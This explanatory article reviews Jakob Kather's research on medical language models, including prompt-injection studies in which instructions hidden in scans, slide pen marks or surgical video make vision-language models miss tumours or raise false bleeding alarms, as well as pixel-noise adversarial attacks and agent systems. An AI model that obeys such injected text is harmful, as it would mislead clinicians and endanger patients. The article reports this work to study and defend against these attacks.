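# Jakob Nikolas Kather on the risks and regulation of AI in medicine

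## Kather's career and his early case for language models in medicine

Jakob Nikolas Kather is a German oncologist and researcher who develops AI methods for cancer medicine and writes about their risks and regulation. He has held the chair of Clinical Artificial Intelligence at Dresden University of Technology (TU Dresden) since June 2022. The chair belongs to the Else Kröner Fresenius Center (EKFZ) for Digital Health, a research centre where doctors and engineers work together. Kather moved to Heidelberg in October 2026 but, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Prof. Jakob N. Kather*, remains affiliated with both TU Dresden and the centre.

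Much of his recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kather and his co-authors argue that medical LLMs are insecure because a line of text hidden in a scan can make a model miss a tumour. They still want hospitals to adopt these models and protect them against attack. They want the models to rely on supplied documents instead of what they learned in training, and they argue that hospitals can run capable models on their own computers. Kather wants authorities to enforce existing medical device rules on AI products and to adapt those rules where they fit newer systems poorly. Nearly all of this work is co-authored, and Kather is often listed last, the position biomedical papers usually give to the head of the research group.

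A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text and that produces text in response to an input called a prompt. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images, so a doctor can give it a CT scan and ask what it shows. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and uses tools over several steps to complete a task. For example, it might search a guideline, run a separate program to measure a tumour, and then write a recommendation. The developers of an open-weight model publish its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. A hospital can therefore use such a model without sending patient data to an outside company. In law, a medical device is a product that its maker intends for a medical purpose and that must meet safety rules before sale. This includes software, so a program that recommends cancer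 treatment can be a medical device, just as a scanner is.

### From tissue slides to language models

Kather studied medicine at the Mannheim faculty of Heidelberg University from 2009 to 2016 and also completed a master's degree in medical physics during that time. He then spent two years in Heidelberg as a junior doctor in oncology at the National Center for Tumor Diseases and a postdoctoral researcher at the German Cancer Research Center, according to TU Dresden's *Clinical Artificial Intelligence*. In 2018 he moved to the university hospital in Aachen, where he worked in gastroenterology, gastrointestinal oncology and intensive care. He led a research group in computational oncology there from 2019 and became a junior professor in 2021. He later took a chair in Dresden, which came with clinical duties at the university hospital there. When he was appointed, he said in EKFZ for Digital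 Health's *We welcome Jakob N. Kather as Professor for Clinical Artificial Intelligence* that his department would cover prototypes, clinical validation and regulatory questions.

Kather's reputation rests on a 2019 *Nature Medicine* paper, on which he was first author, about a genetic feature of tumours called microsatellite instability (MSI). MSI occurs when cells fail to repair small copying errors in their DNA, so short repetitive stretches change length. Tumours with MSI often respond to immunotherapy, but finding it normally takes an extra laboratory test. Kather and his colleagues trained a neural network that could predict MSI in gastrointestinal cancer using only images of the stained tissue slides that pathologists routinely prepare for tumour patients. Papers in 2020 extended the approach to other genetic changes and other cancers.

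That kind of AI takes one sort of image and answers one question, and researchers can measure how often the answer is right. Because a language model takes almost any text and answers almost any question, it is more useful on a ward but much harder to check.

Kather also has commercial interests in medical AI. In *Dr. KI statt Dr. med*, a 2023 lecture on the future of blood and cancer medicine, he disclosed shares in the German company StratifAI, advisory or consulting roles at Owkin, Panakeia, DoMore Diagnostics and Histofy, and lecture fees from MSD, Eisai, Fresenius, Roche, Bayer, BMS and Pfizer. The AI companies work largely on tissue images, the field of the 2019 paper, so he has a stake in hospitals accepting medical AI generally, more than in any particular way of using a chatbot. These interests are a reason to give less weight to his optimism and to look at the evidence behind his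 case for adoption, which others can check.

### The 2023 review

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Kather's group published *The future landscape of large language models in medicine* (Clusmann, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed what LLMs might do in patient care, research and teaching. Kather is the last of the twelve authors.

The review describes paperwork as a promising use for LLMs. Clinicians spend about a quarter of the working day on documentation, and an LLM can turn free-text notes into structured records. It can also translate for patients who don't speak the doctor's language, or put a report into plain words. In all these tasks, the facts are already in the input and the model has to rearrange them, so someone can check the result against the original. This matters for the later argument.

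Clusmann and colleagues did, however, publish some failures on questions that a model must answer from its training. They asked the May 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, what to do immediately for a surgical patient with symptoms of ileus, a condition in which the bowel stops moving its contents along. GPT-3.5 listed eight measures, the third of which was to give a prokinetic, a drug that stimulates the bowel, to "help move the blockage through the intestine". If the cause is a mechanical obstruction, such a drug can kill the patient. GPT-4 did not recommend a prokinetic. Its list began with an examination, blood tests and imaging, followed by stopping food by mouth and giving fluids by drip.

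In a second test, from Kather's own field, the team gave both models a clumsy paragraph stating that MSI occurs only in colorectal cancer and asked them to correct the content. GPT-3.5 improved the English but kept the false statement, while GPT-4 corrected both.

These are single examples chosen as illustrations, so they do not give an error rate, but they do show what the errors look like. The dangerous item was third in a list that looked competent, and it had the same tone as the rest. This is partly because, in the final stage of a chatbot's development, people give feedback on its answers and developers train it further towards the answers people prefer. Clusmann and colleagues credit this step with making the output more credible than that of earlier LLMs. However, it also means that a tired doctor cannot tell from the wording when the content is wrong.

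The review adds that a model's knowledge stays fixed between training runs and that, in 2023, no mechanism existed to ensure its output was correct. Clusmann and colleagues therefore wanted a legal framework in place before clinicians used LLMs for decisions or treatment recommendations, a demand that Kather's later regulatory papers develop. They also wanted non-commercial, open-source models to keep a few companies from controlling access to medical knowledge.

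### Reasoning engine or knowledge database

Kather proposed a remedy in the title of a two-page letter in *Nature Medicine* from December 2023. *Large language models should be used as scientific reasoning engines* (Truhn, Reis-Filho and Kather, 2023) contrasts this with using LLMs as knowledge databases. Kather is the last author. Daniel Truhn works in radiology at Aachen, and Jorge Reis-Filho worked at the time in pathology at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York.

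The argument starts from how an LLM stores facts. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it produces likely continuations of text, and a medical fact is present only in that it makes some continuations more likely than others. A database query returns nothing if there is no matching entry, but an LLM asked about something rare will usually still produce what looks like an answer, complete with a dose or a reference, even when it has little relevant information to draw on. A doctor cannot tell by reading the answer whether it is sound or invented. Even a fact that the model reproduces correctly may have gone out of date since training ended.

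So the doctor, or software acting for the doctor, should supply the facts by putting the patient's findings and the relevant medical literature into the prompt. The model then has to find the passages that apply, compare them with the case and draw the conclusion. It can still get this wrong, but the doctor can check the answer against the supplied text.

Suppose an oncologist asks an LLM for the first treatment of a patient whose colorectal cancer has spread to the liver, and gives no other details. The answer will probably be chemotherapy, because most such patients receive it and most writing on the subject describes it. If the tumour has MSI, chemotherapy is probably the wrong choice, because the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab works better for these patients. The American regulator approved it as their first treatment in 2020. A model trained only on older text would be unlikely to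 suggest it. A newer model's answer might not include the drug, or a question about MSI.

Now the oncologist pastes in the pathology report and the current guideline chapter. The model has to find the MSI result in the report and the branch of the guideline that covers it, check the rest of the record for anything that rules the drug out, such as an autoimmune disease, and return the recommendation with the passages it used. The oncologist can check the answer against those passages in a minute or two. If the guideline is an old edition, the answer will be outdated too, but the oncologist can see the edition printed on the document.

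Kather's group went on to work this way. Kather Lab's *Clinical Artificial Intelligence* lists among its key publications a 2024 paper on using GPT-4 to retrieve and compare oncology guidelines, and the group later built agents that look up sources themselves.

### How well the argument has held up

The complaint about static knowledge is much weaker now that many chatbots search the web before they answer and work from the text they retrieve, a change that supports the letter's argument. Made-up answers have been harder to fix. Models know far more than GPT-3.5 did, but in 2026 leading ones still guess at some questions they cannot answer correctly. Rarer errors may even be harder to catch, since a doctor who has seen fifty good answers is less likely to check the next one. Attaching the source to an answer at least makes it easy to check.

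In *Large language models in healthcare*, Truhn and Kather (2026) describe models as moving from information retrieval towards agentic systems that support complex decisions, with key challenges still unresolved. Two years earlier, in an editorial for German cancer specialists, Kather (2024) had written that now was the right time to engage with the technology.

Some doctors deny that LLMs reason at all. KevinMD's *The limits of large language models in clinical practice* (2026) accepts that medicine is short of staff and overloaded with administration, and that AI may relieve some of this, but argues that LLMs are "not clinical reasoning engines" because they predict the next word. This is a fair description of how the models produce text, but a weak argument about what they can do with a report and a guideline. Whether a model picks the right branch of the guideline can be tested, and its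 training method does not settle the answer in advance.

Such tests were scarce when Kather and his co-authors made their case. Clusmann and colleagues pointed to good results in medical licensing exams as a sign of medical reasoning. But exam questions reward both recall and inference, and a candidate who has memorised enough can pass with little inference. Two years later, the review *Critique of impure reason* still found a surprising lack of studies on how medical LLMs reason, as opposed to how often they are right. A sharper test would be to alter a guideline so that it contradicts what the model learned in training, then check whether the answer follows the guideline or the training.

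A deeper objection is that reading takes knowledge. The pathology report for the patient with MSI may never use that term. Pathologists often stain the tissue for the repair proteins instead, and the report then states that the tumour has lost two of them, MLH1 and PMS2. If the guideline uses the term MSI and neither document explains that the two findings point to the same defect, the model must supply the link from training. Similarly, in the ileus case, a guideline in the prompt would have included the warning about prokinetics, but the model would still have had to notice that nobody had yet established what kind of ileus the patient had. That seems to take both knowledge and reasoning.

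This means the letter's title is wrong if taken strictly, because no model reasons on supplied facts alone. A looser division between engine and database is still useful advice for a hospital. The facts that decide the treatment should come from a document the doctor can open, and the model should use its own knowledge to understand that document.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with a concern in the 2023 review. Clusmann and colleagues feared that students who rely on LLMs would outsource their medical reasoning as well as their factual knowledge, and a model used as a reasoning engine takes over that reasoning. A doctor's check on the answer is useful only if the doctor could have reached it alone. The review's suggestion of a basic introduction to LLMs for every student seems small compared with the problem.

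A model that faithfully follows the documents it is given will also follow them when they are wrong, and someone may have made them wrong on purpose. Prompt injection means placing an instruction in the material a model reads so that the model follows it against the user's intention. Clusmann and colleagues mentioned it in 2023 as a way to steal data from a chatbot. Two years later, Kather's group tried it on medical images.

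## Hidden instructions and other attacks on AI that reads medical images

According to Kather and his co-authors, medical VLMs cannot reliably distinguish the material they should examine from the instructions they should follow. An attacker can therefore exploit this flaw by adding text to an image, without access to the model itself. The group had earlier studied a different kind of attack, which alters pixels to exploit AI models that classify tissue slides.

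### Noise that changes a diagnosis

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes an AI model give a wrong output. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn, senior author Kather and colleagues tried such attacks on models that identify a tumour's subtype from a slide, in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022). They compared a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the image and builds on local patterns such as edges, with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. They trained both on slides from 897 patients with kidney cancer and tested them on slides from 249 others. Both scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means guessing.

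In the main attack, the attacker uses the model's own parameters to calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's error, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. The slide looks the same to a person. At the strongest of three settings, the convolutional network's score fell to 0.43, worse than guessing, while the vision transformer still reached 0.83. On a harder task, telling apart two types of stomach cancer, the convolutional network's score fell from 0.78 to zero.

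Training the convolutional network on attacked images restored most of its performance on kidney cancer, but this works only if the developer knows what kind of attack to expect. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues therefore recommended vision transformers for pathology products.

That advice now needs a qualification, because transformers seem to raise the amount of noise an attacker needs without making the attack impossible. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated a single noise pattern using one transformer-based pathology model and added it to the images given to seven models. All seven performed worse, including six whose parameters the attackers had not used. On a set of tumour images not used to calculate the pattern, accuracy fell by 16 to 52 percentage points. If both papers use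 the usual pixel scales, this noise was about fifty times stronger than the strongest of the three settings from 2022. The 2022 transformer had also failed in an extra test at roughly that strength.

### Why text in an image can act as an instruction

Prompt injection requires no such calculation. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it works in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Software built on an LLM usually combines the developer's instructions and outside material in one prompt. The model turns the prompt into a single sequence of small units called tokens and predicts the next one. Nothing in this process enforces a boundary between the instructions and the outside material. If a recruiter uses an LLM to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to give it a good score, the model may follow that instruction.

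Databases once had a similar problem called SQL injection, where text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so the database never executes the data. An LLM has no such separation. Developers can train it to prioritize some parts of the prompt, or mark outside material as data, but David C describes these measures as an attempt to impose a distinction between commands and data on a technology that does not have one.

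A VLM also reads any text that appears in an image, so a scan can contain an instruction just as a CV can. Scans often reach a hospital from outside practices, on a disc or through a server, and the hospital may send them to the company that runs the model. An attacker could alter the file at any of these steps.

### The 2025 oncology study

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would work on images of cancer. Kather was again the senior author. The team used images from 18 patients with clearly visible, laboratory-confirmed cancers, three patients for each of six image types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of skin melanomas, endoscopic images of the digestive tract, and stained tissue slides. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template that covered any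 abnormalities.

The injected instruction was to describe the organ as healthy. The team placed it in the prompt text, in the image itself, or in another image earlier in the same conversation. For images, they tried one plainly visible form and two that a person would easily overlook. They ran every combination three times, and a doctor judged whether each answer reported the tumour. An answer counted as safe if the model refused to give false information or stated that it had ignored an abnormality because of an instruction.

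The team tested four models from 2024 and excluded a fifth, Google's Gemini 1.5, because its safeguards blocked radiology images. The lesion miss rate is the share of answers that fail to report a tumour shown in the image.

| Model | Miss rate without injection | Miss rate with injection | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
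| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The last column shows the attack success rate, which normally means the share of attacks that work. Clusmann and colleagues define it as the rise in the miss rate. GPT-4o missed 89% of tumours under attack and 22% without one, so the injection accounts for 67 points. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of the attack, but it makes weak models look safer, because a model that already misses many tumours has fewer correct detections to lose. Without an attack, Reka Core found 59% of the tumours and GPT-4o found 78%. The injection lowered those rates by 51 and 67 points respectively. It therefore eliminated about 86% of each model's correct detections, although their attack success rates are 16 points apart.

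The number of attacks is also uncertain. The abstract gives 594, but the sample sizes in the results add up to 509. An earlier version, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2024), used nine liver scans and reported 297 attacks, half of 594. The later abstract probably doubles that count to account for twice as many images.

Comparison with the earlier version suggests that the reported rise in Claude 3's miss rate may be too large. In both versions, Claude 3 missed 70% of tumours under attack, based on 81 answers. Without an attack, it missed 52% in the liver scans and 35% in the full set. If the later paper reused the liver answers for the attacked condition only, the rise on matching images would be 18 percentage points, about half the rise shown in the table. The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are each based on the full 162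 answers under attack.

The attack worked across image types, with average success rates from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for tissue slides. An instruction in an earlier image did less harm than one in the prompt or in the image under examination. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, it made little difference whether a person could easily see the text. One of the two inconspicuous forms affected the Claude models less. Claude 3 missed 14% of tumours with it, fewer than with no attack, which shows how unreliable the figures for small subgroups are.

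### Defences and limits

Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences: adding a sentence that reminded the model to follow high ethical standards, having a second copy of the model check the first answer for signs of manipulation, and combining the two. The ethical reminder cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8%. None of the defences worked for the other three models. It is unsurprising that the second copy failed, since it read the same image and had the same weakness.

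The team attributes the exception to Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. This is plausible, but outsiders could not check it because the training methods are not public. Even with the reminder, more than a quarter of attacks on Claude 3.5 succeeded.

Eighteen images are enough to show that the flaw exists, but too few to estimate how often an attack would work in a hospital. The jump from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance. The models were given single images, whereas a radiologist scrolls through a whole scan. Every image also showed a tumour, so a model that reported cancer in every patient would have scored perfectly, and the study could not show whether an attacker can make a model find a tumour in a healthy person. The companies have since replaced all four models.

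The paper's closing recommendation is more favourable to the technology than its results might suggest. Clusmann and colleagues call prompt injection a fundamental problem that is "not easily fixable", yet they encourage hospitals to adopt LLMs and VLMs while developing ways to harden them, ideally before the models are approved as medical devices. They also want human experts to double-check critical decisions.

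### Pen marks on ordinary slides

Deliberate attacks were a hypothetical threat in 2024, because they need an attacker and no VLM had approval as a medical device. *A pen mark is all you need*, a 2024 preprint by Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues that later appeared in *NEJM AI*, looked at text that is already on pathology slides. Kather supervised the study together with Sebastian Foersch, a pathologist in Mainz. Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to note the number of affected lymph nodes. At five German pathology institutes, 18% of the slides had pen marks, and two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text.

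The team added handwritten-style labels to images of 42 slides and asked Claude 3, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o for the tumour stage, the number of affected lymph nodes or the mutation in a thyroid cancer. Without labels, average accuracy ranged from 31% for the lymph nodes to 64% for the mutation. With false labels, all three models scored zero. With true labels, both Claude models got everything right and GPT-4o reached 84%. The models largely based their answers on the label rather than the tissue. Even the logo of an invented cancer centre had this effect. The models identified the cancer's origin in 90 to 100% of cases when the logo named the right organ, and in 0 to 9% when it named the wrong one.

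Clusmann and colleagues use the term "incidental prompt injection" loosely, because a pen mark is evidence rather than an instruction. A label is usually good evidence, since a pathologist wrote it after looking at the slide, and a human colleague would take it seriously too. The result is worrying because the team then told the models to look only at the tissue and disregard labels, and the models did not comply, as accuracy with false labels barely changed.

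The finding also casts doubt on favourable test results. If a set of test slides contains correct labels, a model can score well by reading them and then do much worse on unmarked slides. This can happen without an attacker or a false label, so it may matter more in practice than deliberate attacks. In analytica-world's press text on the study, *What are the risks of large language or base models*, Kather said that researchers must look specifically at what a model cannot yet do. According to the same text, the team tested only general commercial models, and models trained on tissue slides may be less susceptible.

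### False alarms in surgery

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, July 2026) extended the work to video. Kather is one of its ten authors, and Fiona Kolbinger, a surgeon and co-author of the 2023 review, led the study as last author. The team used 100 short clips covering eight tasks, such as spotting a needle left in the abdomen, finding a polyp or rating a surgeon's skill. They added a false statement to the prompt or to the picture.

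Without an attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, at 0.80. False text in the prompt cut its accuracy to 0.45, and false text in the picture throughout the clip cut it to 0.50. The other three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-o4-mini-high and Qwen 2.5-VL, started between 0.65 and 0.74 and fell to between 0.16 and 0.26. False text in a single frame did less damage, but it still cut GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy from 0.65 to about 0.4.

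The images from 2025 all showed a tumour, whereas Zhang and colleagues used ten clips with bleeding and ten without. They added text that claimed the opposite. On the clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.03, so it raised a false alarm almost every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.90 to 0.67. An attacker can therefore push a model's answer in either direction. In an operation, a missed bleed is the more serious error, but a surgical team would soon learn to ignore a system that repeatedly raised false alarms.

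The team then asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. Under attack, many of these intermediate answers were wrong too, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the injected text disrupts the model's perception of the scene. The evidence does not establish this, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The intermediate answers may have been generated to fit a verdict that the injected text had already determined.

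This also weakens one of their proposed defences, raising an alert when the intermediate steps contradict the verdict. If the steps and the verdict are both wrong, they often don't contradict each other. Checking each frame for unexpected text before the model receives it looks more promising. Zhang and colleagues add that having people watch the screen is not enough, because less conspicuous text also misled some of the models.

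### Whether training can fix the flaw

Newer models were still vulnerable in late 2025. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) independently ran a similar test in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, also with 18 confirmed cancers in six image types. Prompt injection succeeded in 38% of cases against MedGemma, a specialised medical model, 48% against Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% against GPT-5 and 69% against Claude 4.1 Opus. These rates may not be strictly comparable with those in the oncology study, but they are of the same order.

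Pixel noise also still worked. Shiroshima and Takemoto succeeded more than 80% of the time when they had access to MedGemma's parameters, compared with 37% when they calculated the noise on other models. This is a drawback of the open-weight models that Kather favours, since an attacker can download the same parameters as the hospital. But keeping the parameters secret is only a partial defence. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes a transferable attack that nearly doubled the success score of the best earlier method against GPT-5, whose parameters are not public.

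OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved for AI that browses the web, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Since then, attacks have succeeded far less often in tests. According to The Decoder, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in 2026. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

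Results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, but Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection.

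So the pessimists are probably right that training cannot guarantee safety, but "not easily fixable" now understates how much training can reduce the risk. These tests don't show whether the gains carry over to medical images. They mostly measure whether a model obeys a stranger's commands, which a developer can train it to refuse. A false label contains no command, so to resist it the model has to judge whether the text is true. It cannot ignore all text, because scans legitimately carry names, dates, measurements and markers for left and right. Rerunning the pen-mark study on the 2026 models would be a cheap way to test whether the gains carry over.

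Hospitals can also defend against attacks without changing the model. They can mask text that the task does not require, as Clusmann and colleagues suggest for pathology, and protect the connection between the scanner and the model. David C's main advice is to limit what the system can do if an attack succeeds. That helps with AI agents, which can take actions, but does little for a model that reads scans, because the harm comes from its answer.

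The harm then depends largely on how the doctor uses that answer. If a radiologist reads every scan and the model provides a second opinion, an attack that hides a tumour mainly removes the model's benefit, provided its all-clear does not sway the radiologist. If the model's output determines which scans a radiologist reads, the same attack can leave a cancer untreated. An overstretched hospital will find the second arrangement more tempting because it saves far more work.

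## AI agents for diagnosis and the case for running them inside the hospital

Kather's group has been working towards the second arrangement, in which software handles some cases and doctors see only the rest. The group argues that an AI agent can do clinical work if it uses tools and sources, runs under the hospital's control and shows when its answers are uncertain. The evidence comes from papers on three systems, published between June 2025 and September 2026 with Kather as last author, and none of the systems has been used to treat real patients.

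### An agent for cancer cases

The first system put the reasoning-engine idea into practice by connecting GPT-4 to specialised programs and about 6,800 medical documents, including oncology guidelines (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025, *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*). Given a description of a patient and some questions, GPT-4 first chose its tools. It could request a report on a CT or MRI image, outline a tumour, do calculations, predict MSI and two gene mutations from a tissue slide, or search the web and medical databases. It could also use one tool's result in the next step. For one patient, it outlined the tumour on two scans from different dates and calculated that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. After using the tools, GPT-4 searched the documents and wrote an answer with citations.

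Four experts judged the answers to 20 realistic cases, mainly of gastrointestinal cancer. The cases required 64 tool uses, and GPT-4 carried out 56 of them (87.5%). Of its 257 citations, 194 (75.5%) supported the statement they were attached to, 59 were irrelevant and four contradicted it. These citation errors are a weakness because the argument for supplying the model with sources depends on doctors being able to check its answers against them.

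The abstract reports correct conclusions in 91.0% of cases, and TU Dresden's *AI agents for oncology* (2025) repeated this, but 91.0% is the share of statements that were correct. The experts divided the answers into 245 statements and found 223 correct, 16 wrong and six potentially harmful. With about twelve statements per patient, the share of patients with a fully correct answer must have been lower than 91.0% unless the errors were concentrated in very few cases.

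The experts had also listed 109 points that good answers should contain. The agent covered 87.2% of them and GPT-4 alone covered 30.3%. Much of this gap is probably due to missing information, since GPT-4 could not measure a tumour or test a slide without the tools.

Ferber and colleagues considered GPT-4 unsuitable for real patients because their data would go to a company's servers. The open-weight models they tried could not replace it. Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% of the required tool uses and Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%.

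### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

The next agent, MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), handled a whole emergency visit in a simulated hospital record system (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*). It had eleven tools and could order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and admit patients, choosing from more than 85,000 options in total. GPT-4o ran the conversation, and another OpenAI model, o1-preview, drew up plans.

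The 574 cases came from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, and covered eight diseases. MIRA started with only the patient's main complaint. A second language model played the patient and answered from the recorded history. When MIRA ordered a test, the system returned the result from the patient's first 24 hours in hospital.

MIRA's diagnosis was correct in 88.9% of cases. It missed only two of 148 cases of appendicitis, but its accuracy was 77.6% for urinary tract infections and 72.4% for pneumonia. On a subset of 311 cases, MIRA's accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group of four junior doctors and two specialists.

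The doctors had the same information, but the conditions probably suited the model better. They questioned the patient through a chat window. The system had no ready-made panels of blood tests, so they had to tick each test in a long list, which may be why they ordered fewer. The board-certified group requested 28.3% of the blood tests in the original records, whereas MIRA requested 51.1%.

The team kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis corresponded to the final one, so the Boston doctors had been broadly right about all of them. The doctors in the simulation were right about 78.1%. Some of this difference is due to the selection, which removed the Boston doctors' mistakes, but it also suggests that the simulation left out things that doctors use at the bedside. The 78.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how well doctors diagnose real patients.

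MIRA also made mistakes in treatment. It followed guidelines more often than the doctors did, but its antibiotic prescriptions fully matched the guidelines only for pneumonia. A physician who checked 468 of its prescriptions found no dangerous drug interactions, but 15 listed the wrong route for giving the drug. In a separate test with 80 cases, MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed and nine of the 42 who could have gone home.

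Ferber and colleagues conclude that MIRA stayed accurate when they varied the patient's characteristics. However, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when they changed the patient's sex. The drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but 80 cases are too few to rule out a real effect.

### Agreement as a sign of a correct diagnosis

If an AI agent is right about 90% of the time, a doctor still doesn't know which diagnoses are wrong. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, looked for a way to identify the errors, using a version of MIRA that ran entirely on local computers. They tested it on 551 of the earlier cases, leaving out pancreatic cancer. The best open-weight model, Qwen-3.5, diagnosed 90.0% correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 90.7% in the same set-up. On a second set of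 2,400 patients with abdominal conditions, Qwen-3.5 reached 83.8%.

One possible signal is the probability the model assigns to each token it writes. The team took the geometric mean of these probabilities over the diagnosis. For a diagnosis of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the score is the square root of 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.73. Another signal is agreement between repeated runs. The team ran each case five times and measured how similar the diagnoses were in meaning.

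Agreement across runs separated correct from wrong diagnoses better than the probabilities did, scoring 0.860 compared with 0.747, where 0.5 is guessing. A likely reason is that the probability depends on everything already in the conversation. If the agent asks mainly about a cough and never orders a urine test, "pneumonia" becomes a likely continuation, even if the patient has a urinary infection. A fresh run can take a different route. Different routes tend to reach the same diagnosis when the evidence is strong, but small early differences can change the result when it is weak.

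A stress test supports this explanation. When the team withheld the medical history from the simulated patient, which then made up symptoms, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement also fell sharply, but the probabilities changed much less, and for pneumonia they rose.

A hospital could sort cases by how often repeated runs of the agent agree. In a simplified example, five runs form ten pairs, and the score is the share of pairs with the same diagnosis. The agent keeps a case if the score is at least 0.9.

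| Patient | Diagnoses in five runs | Score | Who handles the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Appendicitis five times | 1.0 | Agent |
| B | Pneumonia four times, pulmonary embolism once | 0.6 | Doctor |
| C | Gallbladder inflammation three times, pancreatitis twice | 0.4 | Doctor |
| D | Diverticulitis five times, but the patient has appendicitis | 1.0 | Agent |

The method works for the first three patients. Its main weakness, as Patient D shows, is that the agent can make the same mistake every time.

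In the study, the agent kept 272 of the 551 cases at a threshold of 0.90 and got three of them wrong, an accuracy of 98.9%. Three errors are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The other 279 cases, which included 49 wrong diagnoses, went to doctors. Kather calls this selective autonomy, meaning that the agent handles the cases on which it is reliable and passes uncertain ones to a doctor.

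Some of the errors came from the reference diagnoses. In one case, the agent consistently diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, in agreement with the radiology report. The hospital's coding system had no code for it, so the record listed diverticulitis. Other errors were the agent's own. In harder cases from published reports, it repeatedly settled on a familiar disease and overlooked the finding that pointed to a different one. Even with a strict threshold that kept only 32% of these cases, about one in ten of the retained diagnoses was wrong.

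Outside research supports the signal. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents repeatedly on general knowledge questions. The agents answered 82 to 87% of the questions correctly when their runs took similar steps, and 41 to 65% when the steps varied widely.

In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), from a Chinese hospital and the device maker Mindray, tested agreement between repeated runs on the same 551 emergency cases with a much smaller model. In the half of cases with the highest agreement, 98.9% of the diagnoses were correct. The team also found a method that matched the accuracy of five runs with about 80% less computing. After a single run, the model rates whether the collected findings are sufficient for a diagnosis, without seeing the diagnosis it has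 just proposed. On harder cases neither method met the team's safety target, and their protocol sent every patient to a doctor.

### Why run the agent locally

Privacy is the most obvious argument for local models. The group's LLM-Anonymizer also protects privacy by using a local model for a narrower task, removing names and other identifying details from medical documents.

Running the agent locally also lets the hospital keep a fixed version. A cloud provider can change or withdraw a model, and the hospital's earlier tests may then no longer apply. This matters especially for selective autonomy, because the right threshold depends on the exact set-up. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the program that compares the diagnoses, the share of cases the agent kept at a threshold of 0.85 rose from 62.6% to 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy. TU Dresden's *Dresdner Forschende entwickeln lokal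 betriebenen KI-Agenten zur verlässlichen Unterstützung medizinischer Entscheidungen* (2026) adds that local operation lets the hospital itself control access rights and monitoring.

The gap of 0.7 percentage points between Qwen-3.5 and GPT-5.2 suggests that hospitals give up little accuracy by running the agent in-house. But this test may be too easy to show a difference. MIRA had already reached 88.9% with models from 2024 on nearly the same cases, and errors in the reference diagnoses limit how high any model can score.

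Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that weaker models fall behind on difficult cases. Their small local model diagnosed 84% of the emergency cases correctly but only 48% of the harder ones. A larger, 27-billion-parameter version reached 67% on the harder cases, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 73%. A hospital that buys modest hardware because a small model did well on common diseases could therefore find it less accurate for patients with unusual diseases.

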